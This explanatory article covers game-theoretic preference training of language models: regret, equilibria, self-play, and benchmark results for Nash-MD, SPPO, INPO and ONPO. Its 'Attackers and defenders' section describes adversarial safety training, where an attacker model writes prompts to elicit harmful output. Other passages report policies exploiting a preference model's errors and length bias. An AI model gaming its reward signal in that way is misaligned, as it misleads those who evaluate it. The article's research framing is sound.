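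In small games with known win rates, the robust policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD on every prompt. In a summarisation task, outside language-model judges preferred it to Nash-MD in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues say these experiments illustrate the method but don't verify its guarantees.

The developer also has to choose the radius ρ, and a radius that suits sampling noise is far too small to cover a serious blind spot. Covering the strange answer above, where the model predicts 90% and the truth is 10%, takes a radius of about 1.76. A set that large would also allow the true value of any preference predicted at 55% to be 0%.

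## What do the guarantees assume about the opponent?

A no-regret learner does nearly as well as the best fixed choice against any sequence of opponents, but only while it keeps learning. A deployed language model has usually stopped learning, so it keeps only the guarantee of whatever equilibrium it reached in training. That guarantee covers rivals who answer the same prompts and are judged by the same oracle, but not a negotiating partner or someone who writes prompts to cause harm.

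### A learner and a frozen policy

Suppose an opponent on the three-answer cycle always gives y₁. A Hedge learner shifts towards y₂ and eventually wins two thirds of the time, while a fixed uniform policy wins only half. If the opponent then switches to y₃, the learner loses for a while before adapting again, and the uniform policy still wins half. But if the developer freezes the learner just before the switch, it nearly always gives y₂, and y₃ beats it two thirds of the time from then on.

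Over a long run of the preference game, a learner with average regret r wins an average of at least 1/2 − r of its comparisons, because the Nash policy would have won at least half in every round. A frozen policy with a duality gap of g has at least a 1/2 − g chance of winning each comparison, including the first, against any rival.

For a language model, the gap g is normally an average over the training prompts. A policy with a gap of 0.01 could still lose every comparison on 2% of those prompts, which matters if an opponent can choose the prompt.

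### What self-play needs

The proof that one learner is enough requires that both players have the same role, that their payoffs add up to a constant, and that updates keep the two copies identical. If only the last condition fails, for example because the copies learn from different samples, the developer has to train two policies, but the general regret argument still applies.

| Payoffs | Roles | What low regret for every player guarantees |
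|---|---|---|
| Two players, constant total | Same | Average policy of a single learner is near a Nash policy |
| Two players, constant total | Different | The two roles' average policies are near an equilibrium |
| Anything else | Any | Joint play is near a coarse correlated equilibrium |

When the two players have different roles, each average policy is guaranteed roughly the game's value for its role, which may not be one half. A developer can restore the symmetry by having each model play both roles against the other and adding up its results.

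### When both players can gain

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs don't add up to a constant, so they can gain or lose together. Low regret then says something only about the players' joint behaviour. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of choices in which no player could gain on average by always making one fixed choice instead. In a correlated equilibrium, no player could gain even by a rule that replaces each of its choices with another, such as "whenever I would give y₁, give y₃". Swap regret measures the gain from the best such rule:

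$$\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\big[u_t(\sigma(y))-u_t(y)\big]$$

where σ(y) is the replacement for y. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, state the standard results: if every player has no regret, average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, and if every player has no swap regret, it approaches a correlated one.

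Suppose a developer wants two models to give different answers on the three-answer cycle, and lowers the reward for matching answers from 0.5 to 0.4 each. The models rotate through the six combinations of different answers, so each averages 0.5. A model that always gave one fixed answer would match the other a third of the time and average (0.4 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 0.467. Neither model therefore has any regret, so their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

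The joint play isn't a correlated equilibrium. When one model is due to give y₁, the other must be giving y₂ or y₃. Switching to y₃ would beat y₂ two thirds of the time and match y₃, for an average payoff of 0.533. If the payoff for a match were 0.3, the same switch would average only 0.483, and the joint play would be a correlated equilibrium.

Even then, the 0.5 depends on coordination. If the developer freezes each model's average policy and samples from the two independently, the models match a third of the time and earn 0.433 each. The average policies in this example form a Nash equilibrium, but average policies in a general-sum game need not.

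Ha shows that, for any number of players, the gap to a coarse correlated equilibrium equals the largest average regret of any player. Optimistic Hedge therefore closes this gap at a rate of 1/T. A Nash equilibrium is much harder to find, because even for two players the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient algorithm.

Lowering swap regret also takes more computation. Blum and Mansour's 2007 method gives each option its own no-regret learner, which learns what to play instead of that option. The method then plays a policy that these replacements leave unchanged. For a language model, that would mean one learner for every possible response.

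### When the opponent reacts

Ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed choice against the opponent's actual moves. If the opponent reacts to the learner, those moves would have been different under the fixed choice. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore define policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the alternative too:

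$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Here the loss f_t depends on all the learner's choices so far.

Suppose two agents can each share or withhold information. Each earns 0.6 if both share and 0.2 if both withhold. If only one withholds, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. The opponent shares in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that always withholds earns 0.2 per round after the first and has no ordinary regret, because sharing would have earned 0 against a withholding opponent. But if the learner had always shared, the opponent would have done the same and the learner would have earned 0.6 per round, so its policy regret is about 0.4 per round.

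No algorithm can keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low in this game. Withholding earns more than sharing whichever move the opponent makes, so every no-regret algorithm ends up withholding almost all the time. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

Low policy regret isn't always achievable either. Arora and colleagues construct an opponent who sets every later loss to 1 if the learner's first choice was a particular option, and to 0 otherwise. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because its later choices make no difference, but its policy regret grows in proportion to T. They also prove that a learner can achieve low policy regret against an opponent who remembers only the last m rounds. The learner repeats each choice for a block of rounds longer than m, then updates on the block's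 average loss. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent behaves as if the learner had always made that choice. For a finite set of options, policy regret then grows like T^(2/3), so halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds.

The opponent in self-play also reacts, since it is a copy of the learner. Ordinary regret is still the right measure there, because the proof depends only on how a rival would have done against the policies the learner actually used.

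### Self-play in a negotiation game

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tests self-play in settings where the equilibrium guarantee mostly doesn't apply. Two players discuss how to divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each knows only its own values for the items. Each then submits a proposal in secret, and both score zero if the proposals don't fit together. Otherwise, a player's reward is X + λY, where X is the value of its items to itself and Y is the value of its partner's items to the partner. The game is semi-competitive at λ = 0, cooperative at λ = 1 and strictly competitive at λ = −1.

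In each of up to ten iterations, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and Liao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores. This procedure isn't a no-regret algorithm. The table shows average scores before training and the best averages afterwards.

| Objective | Partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | Copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 |
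| Semi-competitive | Human | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | Copy of itself | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | Human | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Most of the improvement came from learning to complete the game. In semi-competitive self-play, the share of games that ended in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. When semi-competitive games with humans ended in agreement, later versions of the model scored no better than earlier ones. Self-play also added much less when the model had first been fine-tuned on example games. Cooperative scores with humans, for instance, rose only from 11.0 to 11.7.

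Under strict competition, the model did not improve against GPT-4, and about 95% of its games with humans in a preliminary test ended without agreement. It had learned to state its opponent's share in its proposals instead of its own. Two copies of the model can reach agreement this way, but other players don't follow the same convention.

Of the three settings, only this one has constant-sum payoffs. A player can guarantee a score of at least zero by claiming every item, and zero is the value of the game, so optimal players have no need to agree. There is little to learn except how to exploit weaker opponents, so the result is not strong evidence against the theory.

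The study used a model that is now several generations old. Developers have since applied self-play to mathematics and logic problems, and to the safety training described below.

### Several players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO), extend the preference game to n players. Each player's next policy is

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j^t(y)\Big)^{\frac1{n-1}}\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}P(y\succ\pi_j^t)\Big)$$

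The claimed guarantee is that when all players share an oracle, the average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. If the players also start from the same policy, their policies stay identical and the formula becomes the ordinary two-player update. The two-player guarantee still holds in that case, but the extra players don't strengthen it. If they start from different policies, each player's step begins from its opponents' policies instead of its own, so Hedge's regret bound doesn't apply directly.

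With three or more players, a constant total payoff isn't enough for low regret to guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Any two-player general-sum game becomes constant-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and receives whatever keeps the total fixed. The first two players still face the original game, so low regret guarantees them only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The practical version, TD-MNPO, uses past versions of the model as the other players. However, both responses in each pair come from the current policy, and the past policies enter the loss only through log-ratios, much as the reference policy does in INPO. The past policies therefore affect the starting point of the mirror-descent step more than the opponent the policy has to beat. After three iterations on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, TD-MNPO scored 52.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 48.0% for INPO.

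Another version gives each player a different reward model, to represent conflicting standards. This makes the game general-sum, and according to the paper, the equilibrium guarantee no longer holds.

### A leader and a follower

In Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the players move in turn. The Leader gives a response, and the Follower sees it before trying to give a better one. The Follower's problem is easier than in self-play because its target stays still: the best reply to a given response doesn't depend on how often the Leader gives it. With KL penalties of weight τ_L and τ_F and reference policies π_ref and ω_ref, the unique equilibrium is

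$$\omega^*(y'|y)=\frac{\omega_{\rm ref}(y'|y)\,e^{P(y'\succ y)/\tau_F}}{Z(y)},\qquad \pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,Z(y)^{-\tau_F/\tau_L}$$

where Z(y) is the Follower's normaliser, which is larger when y is easier to beat.

Without the penalties, the Leader can always give the response whose worst pairwise win rate is highest. The Leader's guarantee holds against a stronger opponent than the Nash policy's does, because the Follower knows the response it has to beat. The guaranteed win rate is therefore lower, at one third on the three-answer cycle.

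The Leader can also choose an unpopular response. In the earlier example with a fourth response, y₄ narrowly loses to each of the others, but its worst win rate is 49%, which is higher than the worst win rate of any other response. The Leader therefore always gives y₄, which the Nash policy never gives.

The Follower is most useful when a user can ask for another answer. Suppose three responses form a cycle and the user has one favourite among them. Three independent draws from the uniform Nash policy include the favourite 70% of the time. A Leader's response followed by two Follower responses covers the whole cycle, so the favourite is always included.

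Pásztor and colleagues compared the methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a preference model as judge. The Leader tied with Nash-MD, while the Follower beat Nash-MD 59% of the time and the Leader 61% of the time. The Follower needs two generations per answer, so the methods did not use equal compute.

Their algorithm's guarantee covers only the average iterate. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, prove that the last iterate of a mirror-descent version converges linearly when the algorithm can set each probability separately. They use the game to find errors in preference models. The Follower searches for a reply that makes an ensemble of preference models disagree, and the Leader tries to give responses that prevent this. In small experiments with a synthetic oracle, the trained policies found more pairs on which the ensemble reversed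 a clear preference. The search can miss errors that every model in the ensemble shares.

### Conversations with several turns

A response can also be a whole conversation. The framework of Swamy and colleagues already allows this, because its oracle compares complete sequences of actions. A policy conducts two conversations from the same starting point, and the oracle picks the better one. Judging the whole conversation matters because a clarifying question may look worse than an immediate answer but lead to a better result.

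The game is still symmetric and constant-sum, so the self-play guarantee holds. With a KL penalty, last-iterate convergence holds too, as in MTPO, a 2024 method by Shani and colleagues. These results treat the user as part of the environment and assume that the user's replies follow fixed probabilities given the conversation so far. If users change their behaviour as they get to know the model, the game changes during training. If two models talk to each other, each with its own goal, the game is closer to the one in the negotiation study than to a comparison of two responses.

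### Attackers and defenders

In adversarial safety training, an attacker model writes prompts meant to elicit harmful responses, and a defender model learns to answer them safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats this as a constant-sum game in which a reward model scores the defender's response, and a score of zero or more counts as safe. Its theorem is that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt is safe.

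If every prompt has some safe response, such as a refusal, the defender can always give it, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt led to an expected score below zero, the attacker would switch to it, and the players would not be at an equilibrium. The guarantee therefore requires an attacker that can find every such prompt. A defender trained against a fixed attacker has learned to answer only that attacker's prompts.

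The theorem also concerns only the defender's average score. A defender that scores 1 on 90% of its responses to a prompt and −5 on the rest has an expected score of 0.4, although one response in ten is harmful. *MAGIC* (2026) raises this objection and instead analyses a sequential game, where its theorem guarantees that every response the defender could give is safe. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, so it can only approximate a policy that never gives an unsafe response. Both theorems define safety by the reward model's score, so they offer no protection where that score is wrong.

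In this kind of training, one model often plays both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two models instead, and argues that their goals aren't exact opposites. If that is right, the game is general-sum and the argument above fails, because a prompt that is bad for the defender may not serve the attacker's goal.

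## Do these methods produce better language models?

On chat benchmarks, models trained with game-based methods score far higher than the models they started from, and usually higher than the same starting models trained with iterative DPO. It is much less clear that these gains come from approaching a Nash policy. Most runs last only three to five rounds, the results depend heavily on tuning and on the oracle, and nearly all the scores are win rates against one fixed opponent.

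### A tournament of summarisers

Nash-MD was the first of these methods to be tested, in 2023. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts from the TL;DR dataset. Every run started from the same fine-tuned model, which was also the reference policy. The game-based methods learned from a preference model, and the RLHF baseline from a reward model. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then compared every pair of finished policies.

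| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
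| Starting model (best response) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Nash-EMA, β = 0.999, final policy | 97.0% | 46.8% |
| Nash-EMA, β = 0.999, average policy | 97.7% | 47.7% |
| Nash-EMA, β = 0.9995, final policy | 96.1% | 32.0% |
| Nash-EMA, β = 0.9995, average policy | 98.0% | 51.0% |

The mixture number is the weight of the reference policy in the opponent. The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 beat all the others in the tournament. The policy trained with 0.375 came closest, winning 47.0% of its comparisons against the winner. But none of the others was trained specifically to beat the winning policy.

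The best-response policy was trained only to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than any other policy in the table. One possible reason is that comparisons with an opponent that almost always loses provide little information about which of two good summaries is better. If so, a stronger opponent helps because it provides a more useful training signal, whether or not training approaches an equilibrium.

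Small differences in this table mean little. As the mixture weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the win rate against RLHF goes from 51.9% up to 56.1% and then down to 50.1%, which looks more like noise than a trend. The tournament also contains a preference cycle. The second Nash-EMA average beat RLHF 51.0% of the time, RLHF beat pure self-play 51.1% of the time, and pure self-play beat the Nash-EMA average 51.2% of the time. With margins this small, chance could easily have produced the cycle.

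Munos and colleagues warn that their experiment doesn't show one method to be superior. The RLHF baseline used a different learned model, whose quality also affects the result. They also gave all the game-based methods the same settings instead of tuning each one. They suggest that these shared settings may explain why Calandriello and colleagues, who did tune each method, got different results.

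### Chat benchmarks

Most later papers use AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against its own. It tends to favour longer answers, so researchers usually report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for this. The first three rows below are from 2024 and are mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Starting model | Preference oracle | Rounds | Length-controlled win rate, before and after |
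|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO (2024) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | 3 | 17.1% → 28.5% |
| SPPO (2024) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 3 | 22.9% → 38.8% |
| INPO (2024) | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Preference model (8 billion parameters) | 3 | 16.0% → 42.6% |
| ONPO (2025) | Same as INPO | Same as INPO | 5 | 16.0% → 48.6% |
| RSPO (2026) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | 3 | 17.1% → 35.4% |

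On Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder prompts, INPO raised the score from 10.2% to 37.8%. ONPO, the optimistic version, didn't improve on that. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it scored 36.4% and INPO scored 37.0%. ONPO did better on a Mistral model, where it led on both benchmarks:

| Method, from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% |
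| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% |

Tang and colleagues also added RSPO's penalty to SPPO, which raised its score from 38.8% to 43.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The multiplayer method TD-MNPO leads INPO by a similar margin on Arena-Hard, as described earlier.

These scores are weak evidence of general ability. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, rated the tiny Gemma model's answers slightly above its own after adjusting for length. ONPO's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48.6% on AlpacaEval, ahead of Anthropic's much more capable Claude 3 Opus at 40.5%, but on Arena-Hard it scored 36.4% and Claude 3 Opus 60.4%. Zhang and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval rankings have a correlation of 0.98 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. But a correlation across many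 models doesn't guarantee that the benchmark remains reliable for models trained on the judgements of a similar automated judge.

Mistral models trained with ONPO or SPPO scored about the same as before on tests of knowledge and reasoning. ONPO raised the average over six such tests from 54.6 to 55.4, but the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, fell from 49.5 to 47.8. Wu and colleagues report a similar rise in the average for SPPO, from 65.7 to 66.4. In their iterative DPO run, by contrast, the GSM8K score fell from 41.9 to 32.3. The Llama model in the INPO experiments improved more. INPO raised its average over six tests from 55.5 to 60.0 and SPPO raised it to 59.5, and both raised its GSM8K score from 73.4 to about 81. Iterative DPO also raised the average, to 58.8, so most of this improvement doesn't depend on the game formulation.

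### Does the game explain the gains?

A model trained with SPPO or INPO differs from its starting model in several ways, because it has been trained on its own fresh responses, over several rounds, with a particular oracle and loss. Iterative DPO differs from these methods only in the loss, so it is a useful control. Wu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with DPO, IPO and SPPO, using the same prompts and oracle. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with average response length in characters in brackets.

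| Round | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8% (1,723) | 23.8% (1,693) | 24.8% (1,855) |
| 2 | 24.2% (2,028) | 21.1% (2,660) | 26.9% (2,019) |
| 3 | 22.3% (2,189) | 20.1% (2,760) | 28.5% (2,163) |

The starting model scored 17.1%, so all three methods gained about seven points in the first round. Most of that gain must come from what the methods have in common. After that, SPPO kept improving while the other two got worse.

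The DPO run may have been weak, though. Snorkel, an AI company, had already trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of iterative DPO, using PairRM, and Wu and colleagues copied its setup. Snorkel's model scored 26.4%, which cuts SPPO's lead from 6.2 points to 2.1. Tang and colleagues report that SimPO, an offline method that involves no game, scored 32.1% from the same starting model, more than three points above SPPO.

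Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds, and the best model came from round three, at 29.2%. They attribute the later decline to over-optimisation, meaning the policy learns to exploit PairRM's mistakes. If SPPO's gains came from approaching an equilibrium, more rounds should have helped.

Wu and colleagues normally estimated the win rates in SPPO's loss from five sampled responses. When they used only the two responses in the training pair, the final length-adjusted win rate fell from 28.5% to 28.3%. The raw win rate fell more, from 31.0% to 28.2%, but the responses were also about 9% shorter. So using more responses to estimate the game's payoff seems to have made very little difference after adjusting for length.

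### Cyclic preferences or a better oracle?

The original INPO experiments included a version trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Such a model can't represent cyclic preferences, so any gain from that version must come from something other than handling them.

| Method | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
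| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |
| INPO without the KL penalty | Preference model | 41.6% | 36.5% |

With the reward model, INPO still beat iterative DPO by about nine points on AlpacaEval and ten on Arena-Hard. The ability to handle cyclic preferences can't explain this, and differences in the loss or tuning are more likely to. Switching INPO to the preference model added another 5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 on Arena-Hard. That could reflect cycles the reward model did not capture, but the preference model was also more accurate on a standard test of reward models, which alone could explain the gain. The KL penalty added about one point.

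The oracle's errors matter too. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gives a confident verdict on two responses that mean nearly the same thing. SPPO treats this verdict as an exact target and pushes the probabilities of the two responses apart. Their remedy is to shrink the estimated win rate towards one half:

$$\hat P_c=\tfrac12+(1-S)\big(\hat P-\tfrac12\big)$$

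Here S is the similarity of the two responses, measured by a separate text-embedding model. If PairRM predicts a 95% win rate for one response and S is 0.9, the target becomes 54.5%. S-SPPO also adds a loss term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. Starting from Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.5%, almost nine points above the published SPPO result.

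For pairs of responses, this correction preserves antisymmetry and doesn't reverse any majority, so a response that beats all the others still does, unless some rival has a similarity of exactly 1. But if preferences are cyclic, shrinking some margins more than others generally changes the Nash policy. Chen and colleagues prove that the average policy approaches an equilibrium of the corrected game, which may not be close to any equilibrium under the original oracle.

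RSPO's gain is also hard to explain by the equilibrium. Its best Mistral run used a reverse KL weight of 0.5. If Tang and colleagues kept SPPO's step size of 1,000, the penalty weight τ was only 0.00025 and the forward KL term was smaller still. A penalty this weak hardly changes the game, yet the score rose by seven points. The penalty may work mainly by changing the path of training. It also made the responses more varied, as measured by the overlap between 16 answers to the same prompt. Replacing PairRM with a preference model of 8 billion parameters added only 0.44 points.

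### Length and tuning

Longer responses can make a policy look better to one judge and worse to another. SPPO's model beat IPO's on AlpacaEval, but IPO's won when Wu and colleagues compared the final models using PairRM. IPO's responses had grown to 2,760 characters, and they think it had exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. They had also used PairRM to choose the settings for all the methods, which may have favoured versions of DPO and IPO that exploit the same bias. Choosing the settings with another judge might therefore have narrowed SPPO's lead on AlpacaEval.

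Baseline scores vary a lot between papers. SPPO scored 32.8% in the INPO experiments and 38.5% in the ONPO experiments, although both started from the same fine-tuned Llama model and used the same preference model. That 5.7-point difference is larger than ONPO's 4.4-point lead over INPO. INPO's score varied by 19 points across the step sizes and penalties that Nan and colleagues tried. With 805 prompts, sampling error is roughly 1.8 points for a simple win rate near one half, not counting variation between training runs.

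Researchers also have good reason to tune their own new method carefully. Tang and colleagues chose the type and strength of RSPO's penalty separately for each starting model, but compared the results with SPPO at its default settings. Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for ONPO. On the Mistral model, ONPO beat every baseline at each step size they plotted, so its lead there doesn't depend on one particular step size.

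Most papers on these methods do not compare them with well-tuned reward-based reinforcement learning. The papers on SPPO, INPO and ONPO compare them with versions of DPO, IPO or each other. Munos and colleagues included a reward-based baseline but deliberately left the methods untuned.

### How close did the models get to an equilibrium?

A benchmark score can't show whether these methods produce better language models, because AlpacaEval measures success against only one opponent, and under a different judge from the training oracle. A model could improve a great deal on AlpacaEval and still lose easily to another model trained specifically to beat it.

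None of these experiments measured the duality gap of a trained language model. Zhang and colleagues say that ONPO's scores agree with its better bound on the gap, but they report only benchmark results. The gap can't be measured exactly because that would require the best possible rival. A developer could still report a lower bound by freezing the model, training a rival against it with the same oracle, and measuring how far the rival's win rate exceeds one half.

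Existing results already provide one such limit. IPO's final model beat SPPO's under PairRM, the oracle SPPO trained on, so SPPO's final model has a positive gap under that oracle. In the Nash-MD tournament, no rival beat the best policy, but the judge was PaLM 2, and the guarantee concerns the preference model used in training.

Training also runs for far fewer rounds than the theorems require. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a rival at a KL divergence of D = 10 from the starting policy wins at most 55% of the time against the average policy. The regret bound for ordinary mirror descent limits the rival's win rate to 2√(D/T) above 50%, so the guarantee needs 16,000 exact rounds. For ONPO, Zhang and colleagues state a bound that falls like √D/T. However, their proof sets η = 1/2, and at that step size it gives 2D/T when D is greater than 1, so the guarantee needs 400 rounds. ONPO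 ran for five at most, and after five rounds neither bound rules out a rival that wins every time.

ONPO's theorem also requires a step size η of at most 1/2, but the experiments used η = 100. In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim that the last iterate converges at a linear rate, which they did not claim in the February 2025 version. A proof of this would cover the policy that ONPO outputs, but it wouldn't show that five rounds are enough.

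Wu and colleagues also departed from SPPO's theory by training on only the best and worst of five sampled responses per prompt, whereas the loss in the derivation averages over everything the current policy produces. Nash-MD's run of 10,000 updates looks closer to what its theorem requires, at least at τ = 0.1, but the theorem assumes exact updates, and each of these was a gradient step based on sampled summaries.

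The bounds describe the worst case, so a model could get close to equilibrium much sooner. But unless someone measures the gap to equilibrium, the simpler explanation for most of the improvement is that each round makes the policy better at producing responses the oracle prefers, as iterative DPO also does.

### Use outside research papers

Wu and colleagues have released code for SPPO, and Tang and colleagues have released code for RSPO. TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, added a trainer for Nash-MD in 2024, so developers can try the method without writing it from scratch.

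Most of the Nash-MD team worked at Google DeepMind, and several of the ONPO researchers worked at Tencent, but neither paper reports that the company used the method to train a released model. The published chat results come from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the advantage over iterative DPO would hold for a much larger model with a stronger oracle.

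## What does mirror descent do when there is a reward and no opponent?

With a fixed reward, each mirror-descent step makes high-reward responses more probable, and repeated steps move nearly all the probability to the responses with the highest reward. The reward doesn't change with the policy, so the policy itself converges without averaging. Developers have used this form at a larger scale than the game-based methods. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models with a version of it, largely on problems whose answers a program can check.

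### The exact path

Each round of policy mirror descent maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty, of weight 1/η, for leaving the current policy. As before, the solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr(y)) and normalises. Because the reward is the same in every round, the exponents add up:

$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta t\,r(y)}$$

With exact updates, only the product ηt matters.

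Suppose a starting model solves a problem with probability 0.001, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each mirror descent step multiplies the odds of success by e^η. The success rate reaches 50% when e^{ηt} = 999, or ηt ≈ 6.9, and it reaches 99% at ηt ≈ 11.5. Standard RLHF penalises the model for leaving a fixed reference policy, so with τ = 0.5 its success rate would stop at 0.7%, however long training lasted.

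Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities throughout training, so the policy approaches the starting model's distribution restricted to correct answers.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, bound how far the expected reward J(π_t) falls short of the maximum r*. For one prompt, if the best responses start with total probability p₀, the bound is

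$$r^*-J(\pi_t)\le\frac{\log(1/p_0)}{\eta t}$$

To prove this bound, let s = ηt and F(s) = log Σπ₀(y)exp(s r(y)). The derivative of F is the expected reward at that point on the path, which never falls because its derivative is the variance of the reward. The current expected reward is therefore at least its average so far, F(s)/s. The best responses alone contribute p₀exp(s r*) to the sum, so F(s) is at least s r* − log(1/p₀), and the expected reward is at least r* − log(1/p₀)/s. When there are many prompts, Huang and colleagues replace 1/p₀ with its average over prompts.

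In the example, the bound is very loose. At ηt = 6.9 it allows a shortfall of 1, the largest possible, while the true shortfall is 0.5. At ηt = 11.5 it allows 0.60, while the true shortfall is 0.01. The bound is much tighter when wrong answers earn almost full marks. If they all earned 0.9, the success rate would reach one half only at ηt ≈ 69, where the shortfall would be 0.05 and the bound 0.10.

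### How policy gradients can lose good responses

A language model can't follow the exact path, because nobody can set the probability of every text. The usual substitute is a policy gradient, which adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. REINFORCE is the basic version. If each response had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a REINFORCE step with learning rate α would change the score of response y by

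$$\alpha\,\pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y)-J(\pi_t)\big)$$

whereas mirror descent changes it by ηr(y). The extra factor π_t(y) means that a rare response gains little, however good it is.

A common, fairly good response can then take probability from a better one. Suppose the best response has probability 10% and reward 1, a decent one has probability 50% and reward 0.9, and the other 40% is spread thinly over thousands of responses with reward 0. One REINFORCE step with α = 1 raises the expected reward from 0.55 to 0.58 but lowers the best response's probability from 10% to 9.5%. A mirror-descent step with η = 1 instead raises that probability from 10% to 14.3%.

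Huang and colleagues use the term "coverage collapse" for the extreme form of this. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. REINFORCE lowers that probability until it is exponentially small in 1/√ε, where ε is the shortfall the developer will accept. It then needs exponentially many steps to recover. The expected reward rises throughout the decline, so a developer watching only the reward would see progress followed by a long plateau. Sampling a few responses from the starting model and keeping the best would solve the same problem.

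The result holds with exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause it. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent it. The penalty must be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty has a noticeable effect only after the good response has almost disappeared.

Collapse depends on the kind of reward. With a single prompt and a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. Partial credit makes collapse possible, and so does training on several prompts with shared parameters, where gains on some prompts can hide losses on others. With right-or-wrong rewards, the policy also learns nothing from a group of responses that contains no correct answer, which is a problem when success is rare. At a success rate of 0.001, 98.4% of groups of 16 responses contain no correct answer.

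### Resetting the reference policy

To fix this, Huang and colleagues return to the mirror-descent problem and solve each round approximately. A strong penalty keeps each round's target close to the current policy, so good responses can't become rare before training reinforces them. The new policy then becomes the reference for the next round. If the reference stayed fixed, the strong penalty would stop progress early, but resetting it lets the small improvements add up.

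They prove that approximate solutions are enough if the errors are small. After T rounds, the shortfall is at most log(2C)/(ηT), where C is the average of 1/p₀ over prompts. For most prompts, every policy along the way gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model. The condition is that each round's policy has a KL divergence from its exact target of at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

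This requirement is strict. With C = 1,000, η = 1 and an acceptable shortfall of 0.1, training takes 77 rounds, and the error in each round must be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem's guarantee then holds for at least 78% of prompts.

For policies whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, Huang and colleagues show that gradient ascent can meet this condition in a number of steps of order C/ε³, up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the features and weights. The proof doesn't cover real networks, whose features also change during training.

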